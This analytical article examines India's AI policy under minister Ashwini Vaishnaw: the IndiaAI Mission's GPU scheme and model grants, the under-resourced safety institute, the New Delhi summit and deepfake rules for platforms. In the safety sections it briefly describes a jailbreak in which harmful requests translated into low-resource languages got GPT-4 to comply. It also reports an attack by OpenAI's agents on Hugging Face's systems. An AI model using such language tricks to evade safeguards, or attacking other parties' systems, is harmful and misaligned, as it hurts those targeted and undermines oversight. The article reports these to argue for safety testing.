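# Ashwini Vaishnaw on India's AI Mission, Safety Institute and AI Regulation

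## Vaishnaw and the IndiaAI Mission

Ashwini Vaishnaw is India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology and has more say than any other cabinet member over how the country funds and regulates artificial intelligence. Born in Jodhpur in 1970, he studied electronics engineering there and took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. In 1994 he joined the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service, which posted him to the eastern state of Odisha. He ran districts there and later worked in the office of Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. He then took an MBA at the Wharton School and became an executive at GE and Siemens, largely in their rail businesses. He entered the upper house of Parliament for Odisha in 2019. Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave him the electronics and railways ministries in July 2021 and added information and broadcasting in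 June 2024.

His ministry, MeitY, administers the Information Technology Act, under which India regulates online platforms, and the 2023 data protection law. It also oversees the national digital identity system and subsidizes electronics and chip factories. Vaishnaw therefore both gives public money to AI companies and writes the rules they work under. For most of his tenure he talked more about the money, which goes mainly through the IndiaAI Mission.

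### The Mission's seven parts

The cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The government's announcement, *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* (PMIndia, 2024), lists "tech sovereignty" as one of the Mission's aims.

In February 2025, Vaishnaw described the mission's seven parts to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in a statement printed in its *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). The largest part provides computing power, with a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run most large AI models. It takes over 40% of the budget, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila. Another part supports Indian foundation models, which are large models that are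 trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The others cover public datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and "safe and trusted" AI. Vaishnaw had just announced a safety institute under that last heading.

### How the GPU scheme works

The government does not buy most of the chips. It negotiates a price list for other people's.

In August 2024 IndiaAI, the division that carries out the Mission, invited cloud and data-centre companies to offer GPU time. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical evaluation. Officials opened the price bids on 22 January 2025. For each type of chip, the lowest bidder was listed first, and any other qualified company could join by matching that price. Listings last 36 months and can be extended by 12, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

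A start-up, university, small business or public body then applies for GPU time. If IndiaAI approves the project, it allots a number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and the Mission pays up to 40% of the bill.

E2E Networks won the category for the version of Nvidia's H100 suited to large training runs, bidding Rs 170 an hour on demand against a listed market price of Rs 480. The full subsidy lowers that to Rs 102. A user who reserved the chip for a year paid Rs 130 an hour, or Rs 78 after subsidy. On paper, the bidding accounts for much more of the saving than public money does. The real saving may be smaller, though, because the government's own benchmark for GPU time abroad was $2.5 to $3 an hour (roughly Rs 215 to 260), well below Rs 480.

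The winning bids averaged Rs 115.85 an hour across all chip types. Taking off 40% leaves about Rs 70, close to the Rs 67 Vaishnaw quoted when he opened the online portal in March 2025, as reported in Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*.

The announced number of GPUs rose quickly. In January 2025 the qualified bidders offered 18,693, of which 14,461 were already running in their data centres. Four months later Vaishnaw announced 15,916 more from a second round, for a total of 34,333, according to *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. By December 2025 the bureau put the figure at 38,000, and in October 2026 the ministry's website still gave it as "more than 38 thousand", in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup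 Support*.

These are chips that private companies have agreed to rent out at a set price, not a national supercomputer. The counts are imprecise. In March 2025 MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest-bid rates, about 4,000 fewer than the January figure. The state has ordered one large machine of its own, for a government data centre in Delhi.

In July 2026 Vaishnaw assured technology executives in Hyderabad that India would add computing capacity because it was "the need of the hour" (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026). But three months later an official in his ministry said, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The ministry officials, all unnamed, expected to let suppliers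 sell spare GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. They also planned a new bidding round for 10,000 more GPUs under new terms, with the government buying five years' worth of GPU time from the winners and passing it on to applicants as they came.

That moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the state, which previously paid a subsidy only when someone used the chips. The officials gave no total cost. Buying every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years at Rs 115 per GPU-hour would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half of the Mission's outlay. That is an upper bound, and the actual purchase may be far smaller.

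### DeepSeek and the promise of an Indian model

Vaishnaw announced the first GPU list on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower reported cost. In the Press Information Bureau release *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), he hoped for an Indian model within six months, though a later passage gave developers eight to ten months. The ministry compared India's 18,693 GPUs with the 2,000 on which DeepSeek had trained and the 25,000 it attributed to ChatGPT.

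The comparison with DeepSeek is fairly weak. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, describes a single training run on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. India's total combined the chips offered by ten companies, including some meant for running small models and others for training large ones. A developer who needs 2,000 identical GPUs with fast links between them gains little from 18,000 assorted ones in different buildings. DeepSeek had shown that a skilled team could do a lot with a modest cluster. This was encouraging for India as far as hardware was concerned, but less so for the other things it needed, such as expertise.

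In June 2023 an investor in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI on training such models but that Indians should try anyway, and many in India noticed only the first part of his answer. He returned in February 2025 and met Vaishnaw, who said afterwards that OpenAI was willing to work with India on chips, models and applications. Altman now thought India should be among the leaders in AI, and that small reasoning models had become feasible, though still not cheap to train. On cost, Vaishnaw cited the space programme, saying India had reached the moon for a fraction of what other countries spent and would build its models the same way.

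The models came late. In April 2025, IndiaAI chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In May it added Soket AI to build another 120-billion-parameter model, Gnani AI to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI to build a 70-billion-parameter speech model. Vaishnaw's six months ended in July 2025 without a large model trained from the ground up in India. Sarvam had released a 24-billion-parameter model that spring, but built it on an open model from the French company Mistral.

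Sarvam unveiled models of 30 and 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, a little over a year after the promise. It trained both from scratch in India, as Dhruvaraj noted in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026). By August the government also listed launches of multilingual models from BharatGen (a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay), a speech-to-speech model from Gnani and a video generator from Avataar, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The list, which was not complete, did not mention Soket's or Gan AI's large models. The government had selected 20 proposals in all, and it lets the developers keep the intellectual property.

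Vaishnaw was right that Indian teams could build the models, but wrong about the date. It is less clear whether the models compete with DeepSeek. In February 2026, Takshashila judged that American and Chinese laboratories still had the most advanced reasoning models, and that the Indian models would serve mainly as multilingual interfaces between citizens and public services.

### What 93 lakh GPU-hours amount to

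In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the lower house that the Mission had approved 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Running 38,000 GPUs without a break for a year would supply 38,000 × 8,760, or about 333 million, GPU-hours. The sanctioned time is 2.8% of that, equivalent to roughly 1,060 GPUs in constant use for a year. DeepSeek's V3 report gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's full training, so India had sanctioned enough for more than three such runs. But the average project received only about 39,000 hours, enough to keep one eight-GPU server busy for about seven months.

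This calculation has several limitations. The 9.3 million hours are a cumulative total of sanctioned time, not a year's use, and some may not have been used yet. Suppliers can sell the other 97% of their GPU time to other customers, so it may not be idle. The GPUs also vary widely in power. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training of V3, not the earlier research and failed experiments.

At the average price of Rs 115.85 an hour, 9.3 million hours would cost about Rs 108 crore before any subsidy. Yet Takshashila puts the computing subsidy at over Rs 1,100 crore, more than 85% of it for Indian generative models, so the two figures must cover different things. The count of 237 projects probably leaves out the large blocks of time that went to Sarvam and the other model builders, in which case 2.8% is too low. Takshashila calls the Rs 1,100 crore "disbursed", but it most likely includes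 commitments, since the Mission had not been due to spend that much in total by March 2026. Use of the scheme is still low enough to worry the officials who run it, but the exact rate can't be calculated from the published figures.

### Shared infrastructure and the five layers

Vaishnaw argues that the scheme is needed because most Indian researchers and start-ups cannot afford computing power, and that without public help a few large companies would own the technology. "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few," he said in May 2025, calling common computing a principle of democratising it. The approach follows that of India's digital payments network, a shared system on which private companies compete.

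He gave a broader version of this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he also spoke about regulation. When told that the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second tier of AI powers, he said it belonged in the first. He argued that India was working on all five layers of AI: applications, models, chips, data centres and energy. He also thought that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95% of the useful work, so a country did not need the largest models to get a return.

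In support, he cited Stanford University's rankings, which place India third in the world for AI "vibrancy". But the IMF's index measures something different, covering digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation across a whole economy. A country of India's size can have a very active AI sector even if its economy as a whole is poorly prepared.

The layers show where the government's programmes fit and how uneven they are. Vaishnaw is most ambitious about applications. In November 2026 he said he wanted India to become "the application capital of the world", starting with farming, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The Mission's own output is still small, with 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems by July 2026.

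The government supplies data as well as computing for AI models. AIKosh, the Mission's public dataset library, held 367 datasets in May 2025. Bhashini, an older MeitY programme outside the Mission, provides translation and speech tools for Indian languages, many of which have little online text for models to learn from.

Chips are the weak layer. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects with a committed investment of Rs 1.64 lakh crore (Rs 1.64 trillion), and three had begun commercial production by August 2026, but India does not yet have an AI chip of its own. Vaishnaw said in November that officials were still finalising the roadmap for an Indian GPU. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) pointed out that the plans of Reliance, Yotta, Larsen & Toubro and Sarvam all rely on Nvidia's chips. Data centres are largely a private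 business, which the government encouraged with tax cuts in the 2026–27 budget. Energy is mostly outside the remit of Vaishnaw's ministry.

### Slow spending and thin expertise

The official budget figures are the most awkward evidence against the Mission. Takshashila compiled most of them, and the first two entries for 2024–25 come from *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* in Outlook Business.

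| Financial year | Original budget (Rs crore) | Revised estimate (Rs crore) | Actual spending (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | – |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

In its first full year, the Mission spent less than 4% of what the government had initially budgeted for it. Even if it spends all the money in the later estimates, by March 2027, three years into its five-year term, it will have spent about Rs 1,820 crore, or 18% of its outlay.

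In March 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised slow spending but also faulted MeitY for failing to persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money, as ThePrint reported. MeitY replied that the cut resulted from lower spending on the Mission and other schemes in the first two quarters of the year, according to Business Standard (2026). Officials quoted in Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* called the smaller allocation part of a deliberate strategy. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because a ministry that planned to spend less would not have asked for Rs 2,000 crore the year before.

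The Mission's low expenditure is partly a sign that its design works, a fair defence that neither reply makes. Private companies pay for the hardware, so the state can list 38,000 GPUs while spending very little. But the state pays the subsidy only when people use the chips, so low expenditure is also a sign of weak demand. The defence also doesn't apply to the parts of the Mission that have no private supplier. For example, in February 2025 Vaishnaw's ministry spoke of fellowships for 900 engineering students a year, but by July 2026 it had awarded 686 in total.

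A separate worry is whether the Mission's leaders have enough technical expertise. Abhishek Singh, its chief executive at the January 2025 launch, was a career civil servant and an additional secretary at MeitY. One could therefore object that people who have never trained a large model are deciding which teams to fund. The ministry's answer is that experts assessed the proposals in several stages, looking at each team's record, data and model design. The ministry had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025. Outside experts can pick a good proposal, but it is less clear that they can tell a year later whether a funded team's work has gone wrong.

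Sarvam tested this approach in November 2026, when it began selling access to models from DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories alongside its own. The move drew a quick backlash because Sarvam was the best-known beneficiary of the drive for Indian AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* had reported that the state was also expected to take a 1–2% stake in the company, tied to its subsidised computing. The government denied any misuse of its support, which it said was for building Indian models and was unrelated to the company's commercial services. Sarvam added that the new service ran on privately funded GPUs, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

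Some of the anger was misplaced. Vaishnaw had said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's open model could run on Indian servers after security checks, so that Indian developers could benefit from it. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan made the better criticism that the government had picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry that would give them customers and suppliers. The government may now try to supply some of those customers itself. According to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), it is considering asking critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems.

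## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the New Delhi summit

"Safe and Trusted AI" is the smallest of the Mission's seven parts. It has Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years, or 0.2% of the outlay, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The Mission reserved five times as much for overheads and contingencies. Twenty months after Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute under this part of the Mission, the Mission's chief operating officer still described its formal constitution as a future step.

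### How the institute came about

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for risks and work on better testing methods. Britain and the United States set up the first two in late 2023. The following June, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), written for the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, compared national approaches and considered whether India needed an institute too. Their colleague Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, outlined a possible Indian version and expected the country to take its own approach. By October the government reportedly wanted a body that would develop standards, identify risks, share information with other countries and give Indian companies toolkits for evaluating their systems (Sridhar, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*).

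The Ministry of Electronics and IT (MeitY) consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies on the institute's scope and how it should operate. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. Jitin Prasada, Vaishnaw's junior minister, gave the reply, published in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He discussed India's place in AI rankings, the GPU bids and the locations of 27 planned data labs, but did not address either of O'Brien's questions. The first question matters because an adviser can test only what companies agree to show it.

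Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, at the same event as the first GPU list and the call for Indian foundation models. Its purpose was to help researchers and developers build tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety, according to the Government of India's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI's safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) added that the research would use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Neither account mentioned testing the most capable foreign models.

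### Thirteen projects

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office within the IndiaAI Mission coordinates projects that other organisations carry out. Universities, research bodies and companies join by winning projects through public calls for proposals. IndiaAI publishes a list of themes, a committee assesses the proposals, and the Mission supports the winners.

The first call had ten themes and drew over 2,000 responses. IndiaAI had picked eight projects from these by December 2024, before the institute was announced. The second call opened that month, drew more than 400 proposals and produced five more projects in October 2025, as listed in the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The total was still thirteen in July and October 2026.

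Three of the five newer projects detect deepfakes. Saakshya ("evidence"), from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, combines several AI agents with a system for looking up reference material. IIT Kharagpur is building a real-time detector for voices. AI Vishleshak, which IIT Mandi is developing with the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, detects faked audio and video as well as forged handwritten signatures. The forensic service's involvement probably accounts for some of the project's aims, because a detector for police work has to show the basis for its results and withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. It also has to handle kinds of recordings that were missing from its training data, a common weakness of deepfake detectors.

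The project on bias is narrower. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which pays rural Indians to produce language data, are studying gender bias in language models that give farming advice. A model trained mostly on text about male farmers might assume that a woman asking about a loan has land in her own name. They plan to release a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that anyone can use to compare models.

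Others deal with risk assessment and auditing. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, is working with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre on Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of large language models. Anvil, from the company Globals ITES and an institute in Dharwad, is a penetration-testing tool that attacks generative AI systems to find their weak points.

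Few results have been published. MeitY told the parliamentary committee about one, an early method from IIT Roorkee for balancing training data. If a dataset of loan decisions contains few successful applications from women, a model trained on it may learn to reject women. Before training, the method adjusts the data by outcome and by sensitive attributes such as sex.

This work is useful and cheap. Even if the projects received the whole safety budget, leaving nothing for the institute itself, they would average about Rs 1.6 crore each (roughly $190,000). But calls for proposals are a slow way to respond to new models. The second round took ten months from opening to selection, and AI companies may release several generations of a model in that time. The hub needs its own standing team to test new models.

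### An institute without a director

The government's descriptions of the institute are hard to reconcile. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Mission had "launched" it within its first year. But in July 2025 the government had only invited expressions of interest in setting it up, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed it among the new institutions in India's governance guidelines. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work.

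The Mission then advertised for a director, on contract, with applications closing on 2 June 2026. The first duty in the notice, IndiaAI's *Director*, was to lead the institute, "including finalisation of its scope of work". The director would also recruit researchers and engineers, put the hub-and-spoke model into operation, and oversee evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) of AI systems developed or deployed in India. In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, said the Mission intended to add safety projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

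The notice and Shrivastava's remark are better evidence than the magazine. "Launched" probably meant that Vaishnaw had announced the institute and some projects were under way in its name.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a director's appointment, a dedicated staff, a budget separate from the Rs 20.46 crore, or a published evaluation of any model, Indian or foreign. India was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. That autumn, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had expressed hope that India would run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and developing countries.

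Gaps in the Mission's leadership may have caused part of the delay. Its chief executive, Abhishek Singh, left MeitY, and the post stayed vacant until June 2026. The government then gave it as an additional charge to Saurabh Vijay, who already ran the national digital identity authority, according to Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). A part-time chief executive is an odd choice for a programme of this size, and the arrangement can't have helped the smallest part of it.

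Britain's AI Security Institute has little more formal power than India's, since it also relies on companies' consent. But it had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, as a minister told Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 another minister said it was one of a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million, roughly fifty times the five-year budget for all of India's Safe and Trusted AI work. The British institute has its own technical staff, whereas India plans to coordinate staff who work for other organisations. So India mainly lacks money, engineers and companies willing to hand over unreleased models,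 and a law would not supply the money or the engineers.

### Local harms and frontier models

There is a serious case for the institute's focus on India. At the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that organisations in developing countries can see risks in real use that laboratory tests miss. Abhishek Singh, then at the Mission, said that everyone agreed on the need for safe AI and that the hard part was building the technical tools and benchmarks, especially for multilingual settings. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reported both remarks. Aneja has an interest, as the Mission supports her lab's work on farming models, but her argument holds up well, because a British institute, for example, is unlikely to find out how a chatbot handles caste in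 Marathi.

India has been slow to act on it, though. In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that the world's most populous country had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is too strong if taken literally, because researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, a test of social bias in the Indian context, in 2024. But it is a fair criticism of the government's programme. The farming project, selected a year earlier, was the obvious candidate to produce a benchmark, and Vatsa evidently did not think it had produced one yet.

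Others worry more about what the most capable models could do to India. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a Business Standard column, treats frontier AI as an operational and geopolitical risk that the country needs to be able to evaluate for itself. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion piece, warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. In NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit*, the former ambassador Pankaj Saran cites the public call to ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI countries.

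MeitY's position in September 2026 was that India had no reason to slow down, since its focus was on applications. According to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), unnamed ministry sources said that safety did concern them and that companies already had to report incidents to the authorities. Two weeks later Shrivastava sounded more worried. He pointed to Mythos and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and said there was a dire need for regulation and guardrails. Industry experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) also wanted a framework made for India, but they named deepfakes and cyberattacks as the dangers, and cyberattacks are as much a frontier problem as a local one.

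The disagreement is about how far other countries' tests protect India. They do to some extent, because a model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software is good at it in any country. It would also be wasteful for every government to repeat the same expensive tests. But a foreign institute has no duty to share its findings with New Delhi or to test a model against India's payments and identity systems. Safeguards can also fail in other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little online text, and got GPT-4 to answer requests that it refused in English.

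That last result suggests that the institute should test frontier models in Indian languages. The British and American institutes are poorly placed to do this, and it would address both kinds of danger at once. The director's duties are broad enough to allow it, since they cover systems deployed in India as well as those built there, but the budget is a harder obstacle.

### From the Global Partnership to New Delhi

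India has been far more active in AI diplomacy than in testing. In June 2020 it became a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments and experts that promotes responsible AI. It won the chair in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of the preference votes, and served as incoming chair in 2023 and lead chair in 2024.

India also took part in the separate series of global AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Modi co-chaired the third, in Paris in February 2025, with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. That July, Vaishnaw told the lower house that India would host the next summit, building on its role in Paris, and that it would focus on democratising AI to solve real-world problems. In the same reply, he described a "techno-legal approach"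 to regulation, his phrase for using technical tools as well as law, and mentioned research at the IITs on deepfake detection, privacy and cybersecurity, according to ANI's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*.

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Its organisers arranged it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or working themes. One theme was Safe and Trusted AI, and the others included skills, social inclusion, science, economic growth and wider access to AI resources. That week, Vaishnaw called for much stronger regulation of deepfakes, in keeping with the harms he had listed the previous July.

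More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2026) credited India with bridging divides between advanced and developing economies, and with making capacity building, technology transfer and fair participation central. Securing US support was a diplomatic success after the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, though the New Delhi declaration was easier to sign because it required little of its signatories.

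### What the companies promised

AI companies also made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the parliamentary committee's report describes. The first is to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised data, by the next summit. The second is to evaluate models in more languages and cultural contexts, working with local groups on languages that existing tests cover poorly. The companies choose the languages, benchmarks and models, and report on progress "to the extent practicable and appropriate".

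At the Seoul summit in May 2024, by contrast, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The New Delhi commitments include no such promises. They did not cancel the earlier ones, and the commitment on languages could do some good for safety in India, since a company that never tests a model in Tamil won't know how it fails in that language. But the commitments are mostly about spreading AI and making it useful, and they support the complaint that safety had become a lower priority since Bletchley.

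At one summit session, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed international coordination on AI safety. Singapore's Josephine Teo called for rigorous testing and common standards, and Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo said that rules stay on paper unless a dedicated agency enforces them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Deo's point also applied to India, the host country.

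Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection, about the useful applications themselves. Developers may design a weather model for farmers to minimise its average error, but what matters is the harm its errors cause. A smallholder who trusts a confident but mistaken forecast can lose a season's crop, so a more tentative forecast might be safer. Ray argued that unless India treated safety as a design principle, its technology might serve policy ambitions without improving people's lives. This criticism is stronger than the general one about lost ground, because it concerns a safety problem within Vaishnaw's own priorities and does not depend on rejecting them.

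In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, an Indian junior foreign minister, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that the summit's principles included preserving human oversight and preventing misuse, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that developing countries could not take a meaningful part in governing AI until they closed large gaps in capacity.

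By then the more consequential talks were shifting to the United States and China. In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and planned further talks for November. Shrivastava objected that the two leading powers should not write the rules alone and that India had to be part of the process. The demand is reasonable for a country with so many AI users, but India's institute has not tested a model, which limits what India can contribute to such talks.

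## Deepfakes, chatbots and the duties of platforms

Vaishnaw's ministry has moved much faster against online platforms than on safety testing. In January 2026 it gave the social network X 72 hours to account for its chatbot, and since February platforms have had three hours to remove content when ordered to. The ministry's leverage is safe harbour. Under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, intermediaries (services such as social networks that carry other people's content) are not liable for what their users post as long as they meet certain duties. The ministry writes most of those duties as rules under the Act, so it can add to them without a new law.

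### Vaishnaw's case against the platforms

In early November 2023, a deepfake video that put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread across Indian social media. MeitY sent notices to the platforms. On 18 November, Vaishnaw said the platforms had taken some steps but needed to take many more, and that safe harbour would not cover companies that did too little to remove deepfakes, according to Udayavani's *Govt to meet social media platforms on deepfake issue* (2023).

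Modi and the film star Amitabh Bachchan had also raised the issue of deepfakes, according to Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023). On 23 November Vaishnaw met the platforms and AI companies. He told reporters, "We will start drafting regulation today itself," and called deepfakes a new threat to democracy, according to Udayavani's *New regulation to tackle deepfakes soon; Vaishnaw meets social media platforms* (2023). He also promised a list of actions within about ten days. Outlook Business' *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes* reports that when asked about encrypted services such as WhatsApp, he replied that professors at the meeting no longer thought deepfakes were hard to detect, and that the platforms agreed they could detect them without breaching privacy.

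That was too optimistic. WhatsApp can't read the messages that pass through its servers, so a detector would have to run on users' phones. Two years later, the IndiaAI Mission was still funding research on detection. The regulation was also slow. In December 2023 MeitY instead sent platforms an advisory asking them to tell users clearly what the existing rules prohibited. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) pointed out that the ministry had not produced a draft of the promised regulation. The ministry produced one in October 2025, 23 months after Vaishnaw's promise.

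Vaishnaw set out his wider argument on National Press Day, 16 November 2024. He named four challenges for the media, which NDTV listed as fake news, algorithmic bias, artificial intelligence and fair compensation. He argued that platforms' algorithms favour posts that provoke strong reactions because engagement brings in revenue. IANS's *Digital media platforms must curb fake news, safeguard democracy* (2024) reports that he therefore wanted platforms to answer for the effects of their systems and called for India to reconsider safe harbour in light of its diversity.

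The argument is strongest for recommendations, because a company that pushes a false video to a million people has done more than store it. But the argument is much weaker for web hosts and private messaging services, which safe harbour also protects. Removing safe harbour altogether would also give every platform a reason to delete anything that someone might sue over. MeitY has kept safe harbour and attached more conditions to it.

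Vaishnaw made a separate complaint about payment for news. He said news organisations spend heavily on training journalists and checking facts, while platforms that use their work have far more bargaining power, as Storyboard18 reported in *Ashwini Vaishnaw bats for fair compensation for traditional media outlets* (2024). Getting publishers paid would require copyright or competition rules rather than rules that make platforms liable for their users' posts.

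### Two weeks of permission for AI models

In February 2024 an X user posted an answer that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given when asked whether Modi was a fascist. The answer was that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist. A question about Donald Trump got a more guarded answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then Vaishnaw's junior minister, wrote on X that the answer about Modi violated India's IT rules and criminal law. Google said that it had addressed the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

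About a week later, on 1 March, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). The ministry also suggested a pop-up to warn users that a model could be wrong, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

It was unclear how much testing was enough, who would judge it, or how long permission would take. MeitY had no laboratory for testing models. The legal basis was also doubtful, because advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, as IAPP noted, and the IT Act contains no licensing scheme for AI. But platforms could not safely ignore the advisory, because the ministry had tied it to the due diligence on which their safe harbour depends.

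Start-up founders criticised the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). Chandrasekhar then said the permission requirement applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, although the advisory itself contained no such exemption. He also presented permission and labelling as a kind of insurance for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. This was a reasonable defence of warning labels, but it did not explain why a company also needed the government's approval.

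On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement, presumably because of industry's concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The ministry still wanted platforms to label unreliable models and synthetic content. Nachiappan took the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. Reversing course was better than defending a mistake, but a few days of consultation would have prevented it. Chandrasekhar publicly defended the advisory, though it came from Vaishnaw's ministry. He left the government that June after losing a parliamentary election.

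### The rules on synthetic content

The October 2025 draft applied the existing rules to "synthetically generated information" and required platforms to label it or embed permanent metadata, according to Mondaq's summary. A visible label had to cover at least 10% of the display, and an audio warning had to fill the first 10% of a recording. The definition was broad enough to include many ordinary edited photographs.

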